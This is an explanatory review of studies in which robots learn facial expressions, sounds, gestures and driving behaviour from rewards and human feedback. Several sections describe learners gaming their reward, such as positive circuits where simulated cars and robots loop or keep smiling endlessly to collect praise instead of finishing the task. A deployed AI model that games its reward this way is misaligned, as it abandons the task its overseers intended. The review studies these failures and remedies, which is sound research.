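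Two years later, members of the same group ran almost exactly the experiment needed to identify the cause. In *HAPI*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the robot and the search method but changed the feedback. Six people compared pairs of photographs of Nikola and picked the stronger expression in each. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a program that learns to predict human judgements and supplies the reward in their place. They ran one search with the old recogniser and another with the reward model, each using 300 trials per emotion. Thirty-three new people rated the reward model's happy faces significantly higher than the recogniser's or the expert's. The reward model also did clearly better on anger and surprise, but showed no significant advantage over the recogniser on disgust, fear or sadness.

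Changing the feedback repaired the smile, which is good evidence that the feedback had been the problem. The size of the problem is less certain, because in the 2025 comparison the recogniser's happy faces scored only slightly below the expert's, and the difference was not significant. If the program had been exploiting a flaw in the recogniser, one would expect three times as many trials to make the smile worse, and there is no sign that they did. According to the paper, the actuator that pulls the lip corners also needed repair or an upgrade. A weak actuator would hurt any smile, perhaps the expert's most, since the expert could not search for a way round it.

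The new reward favours strong expressions, whether or not they are pleasant. The six annotators picked the stronger expression, and the 33 raters scored how strongly they saw each emotion. The paper describes the results as "socially resonant", but nobody asked whether the smiles were pleasant. A very strong smile can be alarming, and the reward does nothing to discourage one.

### Sounds, labels and gestures that people scored

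A recogniser's mistakes don't matter if people do the scoring. In *Learning to Communicate Functional States with Nonverbal Expressions for Improved Human-Robot Collaboration*, Roy, Croft and Kulić (2024) used people's scores to teach a robot to communicate with beeps instead of facial expressions. The robot had to signal whether it was stuck, making progress or finished. It could choose from 27 sounds, which combined three settings each for speed, number of beats and pitch bend.

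The user heard a sound, guessed the robot's state and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. A correct guess with a confidence of 8 earned the sound a reward of 8, and a wrong guess with the same confidence earned it −8. The program kept an average reward for each sound and added a bonus for sounds it had seldom tried. This reward matches its purpose about as closely as a reward can, because the robot is supposed to make itself understood and the score depends on whether the user understood it. A rating of "good", by contrast, may only mean that the user liked the tune.

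After training, the 24 participants identified the states significantly more often. They improved just as much with a second robot that used the same settings on a different basic sound. Roy and colleagues take this to mean that the learned settings carry over from one sound to another. It could equally mean that the participants had become better at matching beeps to states after dozens of practice trials. A control group that practised with sounds that never adapted would have distinguished between these explanations.

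The starting values had a large influence. When the program began with sounds that people had suggested in an earlier study, it needed about 17 trials on average instead of about 40, and different users ended up with more similar sounds. This is probably partly because the program stopped once a user had recognised its leading sound three times in a row, so an early sound that was good enough could win before the user had heard a better one. The agreement between users came partly from the program's first suggestions, so a designer could not tell from the final sounds alone whether people naturally agree on what "stuck" sounds like.

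Cozmo is a toy robot that moves, beeps and shows a simple face. In *Making Human-Robot Interaction Emotionally Appropriate with Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Manaseryan and Kennington (2026) used a language model to pick which of six groups of emotions would suit the robot's conversation. They first trained the model on 10,000 artificial dialogues. It scored almost 90% on held-out examples but often chose the wrong emotion with real people. So one tutor talked to the robot for about nine hours, over 18 sessions and 542 turns, and answered yes or no to each display while the model learned. The tutor approved of 66.7% of the displays in the first session and 94.9% in the last. The researchers also give a starting figure of 51.4%, which may refer to the model before its live training.

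Ten other people then compared the two versions without knowing which was which. Six agreed that the new version's emotions fitted its speech, and none said this of the old one. This is an improvement, but a smaller one than one would expect from the tutor's 94.9%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tutor judged single turns and the ten others judged the robot as a whole. Even so, some of the tutor's approval probably reflected one person's taste, as Manaseryan and Kennington acknowledge. The tutor may also have grown used to Cozmo.

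*Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Salim and colleagues, 2026) had the most raters of these studies and the most interesting side effects. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write code for gestures to go with 50 everyday phrases on Pepper, a humanoid robot with movable arms, head and torso. In each of five rounds, 50 new participants watched videos and rated the gestures for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity. After each of the first four rounds, the researchers fine-tuned the model on pairs of gestures so that it would favour the higher-rated one, and added a summary of the ratings and written comments to its prompt.

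Ratings rose significantly between the first round and the fifth, on all three measures and for every type of phrase. For example, the relevance rating for gestures of encouragement rose from 2.00 to 2.78 out of 5. Some participants in the first round complained about Pepper's arm movements, and in the second round the model suppressed most of them. By the third round, Pepper was nodding its head where a fuller gesture would have fitted. In the fourth, it began to bow during apologies, which no one had programmed it to do and which raters seem to have liked.

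The model lost arm movements because it followed comments such as "too much arm movement" too broadly. Those comments are instructions, so this was not strictly reward hacking. The loss of variety seems more related to reward. When the researchers removed the earlier feedback from the prompt and tested the fine-tuned model alone, it used the same four or five gestures for everything, including greetings and apologies. The original model, with the same feedback in its prompt, did not repeat itself in this way and occasionally produced something new, which suggests that fine-tuning on ratings caused the loss of variety.

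Lee and colleagues wrote that robots should avoid repeating themselves in long conversations, and they ran the model at a setting that makes its output more random. But their participants rated gestures one at a time, so a safe nod could score well for every phrase and repetition was not penalised. Of all the robots here, Pepper comes closest to passing on all four questions. The main doubt is about the second question, because no one asked what people thought of a robot that greets and apologises with the same movement.

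### Copying people and animators

Researchers still rarely use reward to teach robots facial expressions. In 2025 Yang and colleagues discussed nine studies that automated the teaching, and they describe only the 2018 NICO study as reinforcement learning. In most of the others, the robot imitates people.

Robots that imitate expressions usually first learn as the Einstein head did, then copy a human face that they see. In 2021 Chen and colleagues at Columbia University did this with Eva, a robot head that learned from its own camera images without a prior model of its mechanics. *Human-robot facial coexpression*, a later paper from the same laboratory, describes a robot that learned to predict a person's smile and smile at the same time as the person. *Awakening Facial Emotional Expressions in Human-Robot* (2025) describes Rena, a face with 25 independent movements. Its designers used commands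 that follow expert rules instead of purely random ones, so that the training faces look like ones a person could make. *Morphology-Independent Facial Expression Imitation for Human-Face Robots* (2026) is a more recent paper on imitation.

Like the Einstein head, a robot that imitates has little opportunity to game its training signal, but it can still get an expression wrong or pick up a habit from its training data. It can also copy an expression accurately at the wrong moment, for example by mirroring a customer's fury. No measure of likeness would detect that error, because the robot has matched the face as it was trained to do.

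Reinforcement learning is well established in robot characters that walk. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025), on a Disney Research robot, describes the usual method. Animators draw the character's movements, and a program learns in simulation to reproduce them on a body that has to keep its balance. The reward increases as the robot's motion gets closer to the animator's. In this case, the designers specify the motion they want in full, frame by frame, before training starts, so departures from it are easy to measure.

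Even so, the animation leaves things out. Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, built the snowman from Disney's *Frozen*, with two legs hidden under a soft foam skirt. The robot's feet hit the ground with a harsh noise, which an animator's drawing cannot forbid because it has no sound. The small motors in Olaf's thin neck also risked overheating under the weight of a large head and a costume. The researchers therefore added reward terms, which one can write schematically as

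$$r = r_{\text{likeness}} - w_1 \cdot \text{impact noise} - w_2 \cdot \text{overheating}$$

where the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much likeness the program should give up for quieter steps or cooler motors. They also gave the program the motor temperatures, so that it could react before a motor got too hot. The noise terms reduced the sound noticeably.

An audience could easily have taken heavy footsteps for bad temper, which would have made them an incidental signal. A reward meant to fix a mechanical problem can also create such a signal. The easiest way to cool the neck may be to let the head hang, which people read as sadness. If $w_2$ were too large, Olaf might look gloomy towards the end of a long show. The likeness term counters this by penalising a posture that the animators did not draw, whereas a reward for coolness alone would not discourage a hanging head.

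### Small groups and short menus

| Robot | What the program could choose | What determined the feedback | People who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCub, 2016 | 7 ready-made faces | Likeness of two pictures of the user | Number not given |
| NICO, 2017 | 5 ready-made faces | A classifier's label and the user's reaction | 10 |
| NICO, 2018 | 16 numbers | A formula, then the user | 6 participants, 10 annotators |
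| Nikola, 2023 | 14 numbers | An expression recogniser | 40 |
| Nikola, 2025 | Settings for the same face | A recogniser or a reward model | 33 |
| Jackal and Spot, 2024 | 27 sounds | The user's guess and confidence | 24 |
| Cozmo, 2026 | 6 groups of emotions | One tutor | 10 |
| Pepper, 2026 | Code for each joint | Ratings and comments | 250 |

Clear departures from what the designers wanted appeared on Nikola and Pepper, where the program could make expressions that were not on a preset list. A program that picks from five or 27 finished items cannot produce a new one, so the good behaviour of the robots that worked this way is almost no evidence of whether reward is safe. But Nikola and Pepper also had the most raters, so the difference may be partly because more people were looking.

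Six participants are too few to show how the public would react to a face. If one person in five found a certain expression sinister, there would be about a 26% chance that none of the six would. Rare expressions could also have been absent from the 60 replies that people judged. A face that appeared in 5% of NICO's replies would have had roughly a one-in-twenty chance of being missed, and one that appeared in 1% would have had a better than even chance.

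The searches were also short. The 2023 program tried 100 faces for each emotion, but even if each of Nikola's 14 numbers had only three settings, there would be about 4.8 million possible faces. Bayesian optimisation chooses its trials well, but it can still miss a small region where the recogniser makes a huge mistake. A robot that kept learning for a year in a hotel lobby would have far more time to find such a region. Raters also saw Nikola only in still photographs, so they could not have noticed a smile that appeared too fast or lasted too long.

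## Studies of how people give feedback to learning machines

The people who rewarded NICO, Cozmo and Pepper each had their own taste, but trainers also share habits. Some of these habits can cause a program to learn the wrong behaviour even when each judgement is sensible.

A programmed reward follows a rule, such as giving a robot 1 for reaching its charging dock and 0 for everything else. The number arrives at once, and the same event always earns the same number. A person who presses a button for "good" reacts a moment late, may be trying to encourage the robot or hint at its next move, and may become stricter as the robot improves. The program receives a number in both cases, and most early programs treated human feedback the same way as programmed reward.

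### Teaching Sophie to bake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested whether people give reward in the way reinforcement learning programs are designed to use it. Eighteen people taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to mix a batter and put it in the oven. They could not tell Sophie what to do, but they could drag the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and 1, and click on an object to show that the reward was about that object.

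Seventeen of the 18 participants succeeded. On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already praised more than they punished in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still doing the task badly, so the robot's improvement does not fully explain the high share of praise. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), give the figure as 16 of 18, citing a 2008 article by Thomaz and Breazeal. In interviews, several participants said they believed Sophie would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people stopped punishing because the robot did not visibly react to it.

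Many participants used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. Eight of them gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. An empty bowl on the shelf is no progress towards a cake, so they presumably wanted Sophie to pick it up. The program credited each reward to whatever Sophie had just done, so if Sophie had just put down the eggs, a reward meant as a hint about the bowl was treated as praise for putting down the eggs.

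Some of the surplus praise may therefore have been guidance, since a hint to pick something up is naturally positive. The clicks may exaggerate how often people give hints, because the instructions explained a click as a way of telling Sophie "this is what I'm talking about", which could encourage people to point at things. But *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012), by Knox, Breazeal and Stone, reports that people responded to actions that had not yet happened in informal tests of a different system.

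Giving people a proper way to offer hints seems to help. In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal changed Sophie so that users could guide it as well as reward it, and found significant improvements on several measures of learning. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a summary of the project, recommends that a learner show what it is about to do, for example by looking at the object it means to pick up, which on a real robot would make gaze part of the teaching.

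### TAMER and the toy tantrum

Knox and Stone built a learning method around the way people judge. They called it TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. It assumes that a person who judges an action has already thought about where the action will lead. If so, each press of the button is a complete verdict, and the program has no need to add up later rewards. It only has to predict how the person would rate each possible action now, and choose

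$$a = \arg\max_a \hat{R}_H(s,a)$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ is an action and $\hat{R}_H(s,a)$ is the predicted human reward. This amounts to a discount factor of 0.

Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), tried TAMER on Nexi, a wheeled social robot at MIT. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. The program's only inputs about its surroundings were the distance and angle to an object that the trainer could carry around the room. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1.

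The program first had to work out which action a press referred to. It assumed the trainer was reacting to something that happened 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. Suppose Nexi stops moving forward and begins to turn left 0.4 seconds before the trainer presses the +1 button. The turn fills a third of the window, so turning left gets about a third of the credit and moving forward gets the rest.

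To predict the reward for an action, the program looked up earlier occasions when Nexi had taken that action with the object in a similar place. It took the rewards from the closest matches, shrank those from less similar places towards zero, and averaged the results. Without the shrinking, a few early punishments could have made the program stop choosing an action altogether.

Knox taught Nexi five behaviours.

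| Behaviour | What Nexi had to do | Active training (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, drive up and stop just in front of it | 27.3 |
| Keep conversational distance | Drive up and stop about two feet away | 9.5 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces the opposite direction | 5.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still while the object is close in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 |
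| Magnetic control | Move as if an object behind its back repels it | 7.3 |

In the toy tantrum, the object represents a toy. Nexi acts content while it has the toy, and when somebody takes it away, the robot swings left and right as if to get it back. The program had no representation of a tantrum and did not take into account which way Nexi had last turned, so the swinging had to come from different turns for different positions of the toy. Each turn lasted 2.5 seconds and moved the robot by at most about 21 degrees.

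The tantrum is good evidence that feedback alone can produce a display. Knox and colleagues taught the last four behaviours in consecutive sessions with the same robot and program, changing only the rewards and how the trainer moved the object. But the trainer wanted a tantrum, so it was not an unintended expression. The paper also reports no test of whether other people recognised the behaviour as a tantrum, and a stranger might think that Nexi was looking for the object or had broken down.

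Nearly all the failed sessions happened because the program's information did not match what the trainer saw. Nexi took a moment to start moving after the program chose an action, so the trainer's feedback could be applied to the wrong action. The researchers made each action last long enough for the trainer to respond to it. The most common failure occurred when the toy left the range of the tracking cameras and the program kept using its last recorded position. If the trainer then punished Nexi for ignoring the toy, the program learned that its action was wrong for the toy's old position. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the toy, and the next four behaviours all succeeded.

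The training times do not show that a tantrum is easier to teach than an approach, because Knox taught "go to" first, before the alarm and with a worse teaching strategy. By the time he taught the others, he had half a day's more practice. He also knew exactly how the program worked. Someone at home would have to work out both the program and a good teaching strategy from a robot that sometimes learned the wrong thing for no visible reason.

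### A smile that never ends

TAMER ignores later rewards, as the 2018 NICO program did. When a program counts them, generous praise can cause a different problem.

Take an invented example. A robot greets visitors in a lobby. It earns 1 for every step that it keeps smiling at a visitor, and 2, once, for ending the greeting. Ending now is worth 2. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, smiling for ever is worth

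$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

At a factor of 0.9 this is 10, so the robot never stops. The same is true for any factor above 0.5. A compromise does not help. If the robot smiles for $n$ steps and then ends the greeting, it gets

$$(1-\gamma^n)\,\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n \cdot 2$$

which is a weighted average of the two extremes and therefore never beats the better one.

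Each reward is reasonable on its own, since a smile deserves some credit and a completed greeting deserves more. Together, they produce a robot that keeps grinning and won't let the visitor go, which is a gamed display. The designers could increase the reward for finishing the greeting, but it would have to exceed 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. With no discounting, no finite reward would be enough.

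Knox and Stone call this the problem of positive circuits. A positive circuit is any sequence of actions that brings the learner back to where it started with more praise than punishment. Holding a single pose can be one, and so can looking away and back again if the robot earns a little praise each time.

The problem matters because people tend to praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had taught TAMER programs, 27 of them to play Tetris and 19 to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive reward even though their programs could not clear ten lines a game. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, cite Knox and Stone as finding that 17% of Tetris participants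 praised terrible play. Eight of 27 is 30%, and the 17% probably comes from dividing by all 46 trainers.

Knox and Stone then had a program maximise the reward predictions learned from the 19 driving trainers, using 15 different discount factors. The engine is too weak for a direct climb, so the car has to rock back and forth to reach the top. At a discount factor of 1, the car's performance was the worst possible for all 19 trainers, and at 0.99 it was the worst possible for 18 of them. Yet for every trainer, the car collected more predicted reward at a factor of 1 than at 0. The researchers watched five of the cars that failed at a factor of 1, and all five were going round in circuits.

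At a factor of 1, the cars drove well at first but then got rapidly worse, so an experimenter who stopped early would have reported success. How long the cars drove well varied between trainers.

These trainers had taught a program that ignored later rewards, and they might have praised differently if it had counted them. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment, in which 42 people recruited online taught a simulated robot to cross a small maze. Each person's program used one of five discount factors from 0 to 1. Performance fell steadily as the factor rose. Programs with a factor of 0 reached the goal all five times significantly more often than those with 0.9 or 1, but the difference from those with 0.7 was not significant.

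At each discount factor, the programs that never reached the goal had received a more positive mix of feedback than any that did. Knox and Stone call their explanation speculative, but the pattern is hard to explain another way. If failure had shaped the feedback, people would probably have punished a robot that never arrived. Some trainers did adapt. One, with a discount factor of 0.9, reported that the reward key produced little response and that only punishment worked. But the feedback still contained at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 cases, including those of half the people who had mostly punished.

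### Loops without a human teacher

The same thing can happen when no person gives the feedback. In adversarial imitation learning, a program called a discriminator is trained to distinguish an expert's actions from the learner's, and the learner is rewarded for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. One common formula for this reward is always positive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) shows why this discourages the learner from finishing.

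Suppose a perfect discriminator pays $R$ for each expert action and nothing for any other, and the learner is one step from the end. Finishing earns $R$. Alternatively, the learner can make a wrong move for nothing, correct it for $R$, and repeat this for ever. That is worth

$$0 + \gamma R + 0 + \gamma^3 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,R$$

which is more than $R$ whenever $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.618. Most programs use a factor close to 1.

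Jena and colleagues tested the effect of always-positive rewards in five simulated tasks, such as fetching a key to open a door. The learner succeeded in 3% of trials on the easiest task and in none on the other four, and its attempts ran until time was up. A robot that learned greetings this way could perform the rest of a good greeting correctly but fail to end it with a goodbye.

Making every reward negative creates the opposite fault, because the learner loses less by ending the episode early. In one task it had to open a red door, but opening any of four doors ended the episode. With always-negative rewards from a trained discriminator, it still succeeded 93% of the time, but it did worse on the other two tasks that could end in the wrong way. Jena and colleagues instead used a reward that is positive for expert-like actions and negative for others, so that a wrong move loses as much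 reward as correcting it gains. This raised success to between 91% and 100% on all five tasks, which were all simulated. It works because the discriminator can compare the learner's actions with examples from the expert. Human trainers would have to punish as readily as they praise, but the records from Tetris and the simulated car suggest that they punish less readily.

### Whether a cute face earns more praise

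An appealing face on a robot might make the positive bias worse. Eggers and colleagues had 14 people judge recordings of a robot arm picking up a soft toy and putting it down. A tablet above the arm showed either a cute face, with large eyes placed low, or a plainer one, with small eyes placed high. Each person saw two successful and two failed attempts with each face, and could press a key to give positive or negative feedback at any time.

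Participants rated the cute face 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness and the plain face 2.8. They gave an average of 2.65 positive judgements for every negative one with the cute face, and 1.71 with the plain face. This difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.061, on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction). The paper nevertheless concludes that cuteness has a statistical effect. The gripper also broke down on the second day, and people tended to prefer whichever robot they saw first. The study gives a reason to run a larger one, but it is weak evidence about cuteness.

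This study helps explain why people are generous. The participants knew that they were watching recordings and that the researchers would use their feedback only later, so they can't have stopped punishing the robot because it ignored them, which was one possible explanation for the generosity of Sophie's teachers. Half the attempts failed, but people still gave more praise than criticism, even when the robot had the plain face, and some encouraged it or said it was "trying his best". They may have been praising the good parts of a failed attempt, but sympathy seems to play some part.

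If a larger study confirmed the effect, it would matter most for robots that learn their expressions from the same people who judge their work. Such a robot could get more reward by looking sweet than by improving its grip, even if nobody meant to reward its expressions.

### Reward as a message

Arguably, people who give rewards are communicating, and the trouble starts when a program treats the reward as something to collect. A trainer might say "good" when a robot turns to a visitor, and "good" again when it smiles. A human apprentice would take this as information about which actions were right, and would not think to turn away and back again to hear "good" more often. But a program that adds up rewards gains nearly ten times as much from ten repetitions as from one.

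The positive circuits support this view. If people thought of reward as a quantity that the learner accumulates, they would presumably avoid rewarding it for going round in circles, but most of the maze trainers did not. The rewards for Sophie's empty bowl also fit, since they make sense as messages but not as something the robot earned by its actions. But the evidence does not exclude other explanations. People may think of reward as something earned and fail to notice the loop, which is not obvious until someone points it out. Sophie's teachers who thought that praise would help the robot learn may have been trying to motivate it, rather than to instruct it or reward it for what it had done.

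If trainers are making mistakes, better instructions might help, but if they are communicating sensibly, designers should change how the program interprets their feedback.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a low discount factor, which researchers were already using before anyone explained why. Knox and Stone (2014) note in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that programmed rewards rarely come with a factor below 0.9, whereas studies with human trainers had used factors such as 0.7 and 0.75. One study used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for just 13% of its value.

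Nexi shows that a factor of 0 can work on a real robot, but the trainer must in effect teach the right action for every situation. In the greeting example, a robot with any factor below 0.5 ends the greeting at once, without smiling. To get three steps of smiling and then a goodbye at a factor of 0, the trainer has to reward smiling more than ending for the first three steps and less from the fourth, and the program has to know how long the robot has been smiling. If the program planned ahead, the trainer could just specify the goal. The program might then find a better way to reach it than the trainer knew, or another way when somebody blocked the usual one.

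In their 2014 paper, Knox and Stone keep the planning but change the task. When the learner reaches the goal, it goes back to the start and can keep receiving reward, so it gives up less by finishing. With this change, people successfully taught programs that took later rewards into account, which the researchers describe as a first. The benefit shrank when the program calculated mainly for situations close to its current one, as it would probably have to in a complicated world.

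The effect of this remedy depends on how busy the lobby is. If a new visitor arrives immediately after each goodbye, a robot that ends every greeting immediately gets a reward of 2 per step, so it will dismiss everyone. If the lobby stays empty for two steps after each visitor, ending greetings immediately yields a reward of 2 every three steps, and a robot with a discount factor near 1 does better by keeping its current visitor.

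Another approach adds extra rewards in a form that cannot pay for going in circles. Animal trainers speak of shaping when they reward closer and closer approximations to a behaviour, as Knox and Stone note in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*. In reinforcement learning the word more often means combining an extra reward with the one that already defines the task. Ng, Harada and Russell, whose 1999 paper Knox and Stone cite in connection with positive circuits, proposed potential-based shaping, in which the extra reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ is

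$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ is a number that designers give to each situation to show how promising it is. In the lobby, $\Phi$ could be 0 when the robot is ignoring the visitor, 1 when it has made eye contact and 2 when it is smiling. With no discounting, the extra rewards around a loop from ignoring to eye contact to smiling and back to ignoring are

$$(1-0) + (2-1) + (0-2) = 0$$

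Each situation's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the rewards around any loop add up to zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding the smile for another step gives a reward of $0.9 \times 2 - 2 = -0.2$, a small penalty.

Potential-based shaping does not change which behaviour is best under the original reward, which is an advantage if that reward is sound. In the greeting example it is not, because the reward of 1 per step for smiling is part of the task reward, and the endless smile would remain the best choice after shaping. The designers would have to write a separate reward for a completed greeting and treat the praise as a hint. They might, for instance, use a person's approval of each situation as its potential and reward the robot only for changes in it. A person with a button cannot easily give such rewards directly, because they would have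 to take away exactly as much for each backward step as they had given for the forward step. None of the studies of human trainers discussed here tried this method, on a robot or in simulation.

COACH, a method from 2017, changes the interpretation of the feedback instead. It treats a press as a comment on the robot's current policy, meaning that the action was better or worse than what the robot usually does. The quantity that matters is the advantage,

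$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of the action and $V(s)$ is the average value of what the robot currently does in that situation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a smile is worth 0.8 and a blank look 0.2. If the robot smiles half the time, the average is 0.5 and a smile has an advantage of 0.3. Once it smiles 90% of the time, the average is 0.74 and the advantage is only 0.06. A trainer who comments on improvement will by then have almost stopped praising smiles. TAMER would take the fading praise as a sign that smiling had become a worse thing to do. COACH expects it to fade, and does not add up praise as something to collect.

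COACH depends on trainers praising less as the robot improves, but Sophie's teachers gave more feedback per action as the session went on, because they realised that their feedback was working. If people continue to praise a smile that the robot has already learned, COACH will push it to smile even more reliably. If they praise everything, the feedback doesn't show which action is better, and the robot may settle on whatever it tried first. COACH's developers used it to teach a physical robot several behaviours, so, like TAMER, it has worked outside simulation.

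## Studies of how people read a robot's behaviour as expression

Sophie's and Nexi's teachers knew they were training a robot. Most people who meet a robot in a street or corridor are not training it, but they still have to guess from its movements what it will do next, so they may see an expression in a movement that nobody trained as one.

### The car that backs up

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated car that met a human driver at a crossing. The car backed up slightly, and the human went first. The researchers had not programmed any signals.

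Planning programs for autonomous cars traditionally predicted where other cars would go and kept out of their way. Sadigh and colleagues' program assumed that what the other driver does depends on what the car does. It looked for the plan

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad u_H^*(x_0,u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H)$$

Here $x_0$ is the current situation, and $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the car's and the driver's steering and acceleration over the next few moments. The inner maximisation, on the right, finds the driver's best response to a given plan, using $R_H$, an estimate of what drivers care about. The outer maximisation finds the plan that earns the car the most reward, $R_R$, given that response.

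This can make a car reverse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the car has three possible plans, and the driver gets 0 for waiting.

| Car's plan | Driver's reward for going | Predicted reply | Car's reward for its own driving | Same, plus 5 if the driver goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creep forward | −4 | Waits | 1 | 1 |
| Stay still | −1 | Waits | 0 | 0 |
| Back up slightly | 2 | Goes | −1 | 4 |

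The car creeps forward if the reward covers only its own driving. If the designers add 5 to the reward for letting the driver go first, the car backs up, because no other plan changes how the driver responds.

This is planning with a given reward rather than learning from praise. The only learning took place beforehand, when the researchers estimated $R_H$ by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain a person's behaviour. According to Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), the data came from a single driver in a simulator. The estimate combined a few simple preferences, such as staying in lane, driving near the speed limit and avoiding collisions.

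Ten people then drove in the simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car's reward covered only its own driving. In the experimental condition, the researchers added a term for what they wanted the human to do. When they penalised the human's speed, the car cut in ahead and people slowed down. When they rewarded the human's position to the left or right, the car blocked two lanes and people moved into the third. At the crossing, people went first significantly more often in the experimental condition than in the control (χ² = 106.4, p < 0.0001). The effects on speed and lane were also significant, although people didn't respond exactly as the model predicted. In simulation, the car also cut in front of a driver just to reach its own goal sooner.

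In the model, the driver wants to move forward without hitting the car, so when the car backs up to make room, going becomes the driver's best choice. The car backs up because the program rewards it for letting the driver go first. The calculation has no term for signalling, but backing up works as a signal because one term rewards an effect on another person, and signals can produce such effects. If the program had treated the driver as a moving obstacle, it would have predicted the same path for the driver whatever the car did, and reversing would not have increased the reward.

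It is less clear why the real drivers went. They may have taken the movement to mean "after you" or simply seen a gap, and the study recorded only what they did. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by starting the car slightly further back in some trials, so that drivers had the same gap but didn't see the car reverse.

Quanta Magazine's remark about self-driving cars that developed a habit of backing up almost certainly refers to this result. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues also uses a four-way stop as its setting. But the cars were simulated. "Habit" is also misleading, because the program calculated the movement afresh each time instead of acquiring it through repetition. The designers also wanted the human to go first. The case therefore fails the first question of the test and probably the third, but it shows how a reward can produce a signal nobody designed.

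### A nudge that looks like impatience

In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues from the same group describe a car that inches forward at a crossing to find out whether it can go through. The car makes this movement, which people might dislike, because its reward includes a term for reducing its uncertainty about the other driver.

Suppose the program gives equal odds to the driver being attentive or distracted. Suppose also that an attentive driver would brake 90% of the time if the car edged forward, and a distracted one 20% of the time. If the driver brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises to

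$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

According to Sadigh, cars that probed drivers by moving identified the drivers' state significantly more accurately than cars that only watched, both in simulation and with real users.

The other driver sees a car pushing into the crossing, but not the probabilities behind the move, and may well decide that the car is impatient or aggressive. The nudge would then be an incidental signal, and a reward for information does not discourage such signals unless the designers also penalise alarming people.

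How drivers respond also depends on what they expect of a particular car. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) modelled people's responses to three types of autonomous car. In one scenario, the autonomous car entered the crossing first. When it was close, people braked for two of the types but accelerated for the third. That type did not yield, and people apparently expected it to clear the crossing quickly. Similarly, a driver who had learned to associate reversing with parking might wait, instead of going first, when a car backed up. Sadigh's original model could not account for such differences because it used the same estimated preferences for every driver.

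### Emotions taken from the learning signal

Some researchers want robots to display something about their learning so that people can follow it. When a learning robot does something odd, people can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it is experimenting or has learned the wrong thing and needs correcting.

Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, propose that a robot should derive its displays from the temporal-difference error, a number that many reinforcement learning programs already calculate:

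$$TD = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The first two terms are the reward just received and the discounted value of the best next action. The last is the program's earlier estimate of the action's value. In this scheme, the robot shows joy when the error is positive and distress when it is negative. Hope and fear work the same way, but for errors the program predicts by simulating what might happen next.

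In Broekens and Chetouani's example, the owner of a new household robot finds it wandering around the bedroom and assumes it is lost. If the robot looks joyful, she can tell it is learning something and leave it alone. If she pushes it towards the living room, it shows distress and then fear, so she lets go.

But the display follows the difference between the outcome and the program's prediction, and people may expect it to follow the outcome. For example, a robot might receive praise worth 1 for a smile, with no later rewards to consider. If the program had predicted 0.2, the error is 0.8 and the robot looks delighted. Once the program has learned to predict 1, the same praise produces no display of joy. If the trainer then gives only 0.7, the robot looks distressed despite the praise. COACH assumes that trainers praise less as a robot improves, and a trainer who did so would see this robot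 start to look unhappy just as it mastered the task.

Broekens and Chetouani are not sure that joy is the right signal that learning is going well, and they suggest that continued distress might be better shown as frustration. They also leave open how strongly and for how long a robot should express an error.

### Faces that people took personally

In 2021, Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues tested a humanoid robot that learned from a person's feedback and displayed emotions according to how its learning was going. Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues report in *Transparent Interactive Reinforcement Learning using Emotional Behaviours* that people preferred this robot to a mechanical one but misread its displays of doubt. Its facial expressions were meant to show how certain it was, but people took them as reactions to the feedback they had just given.

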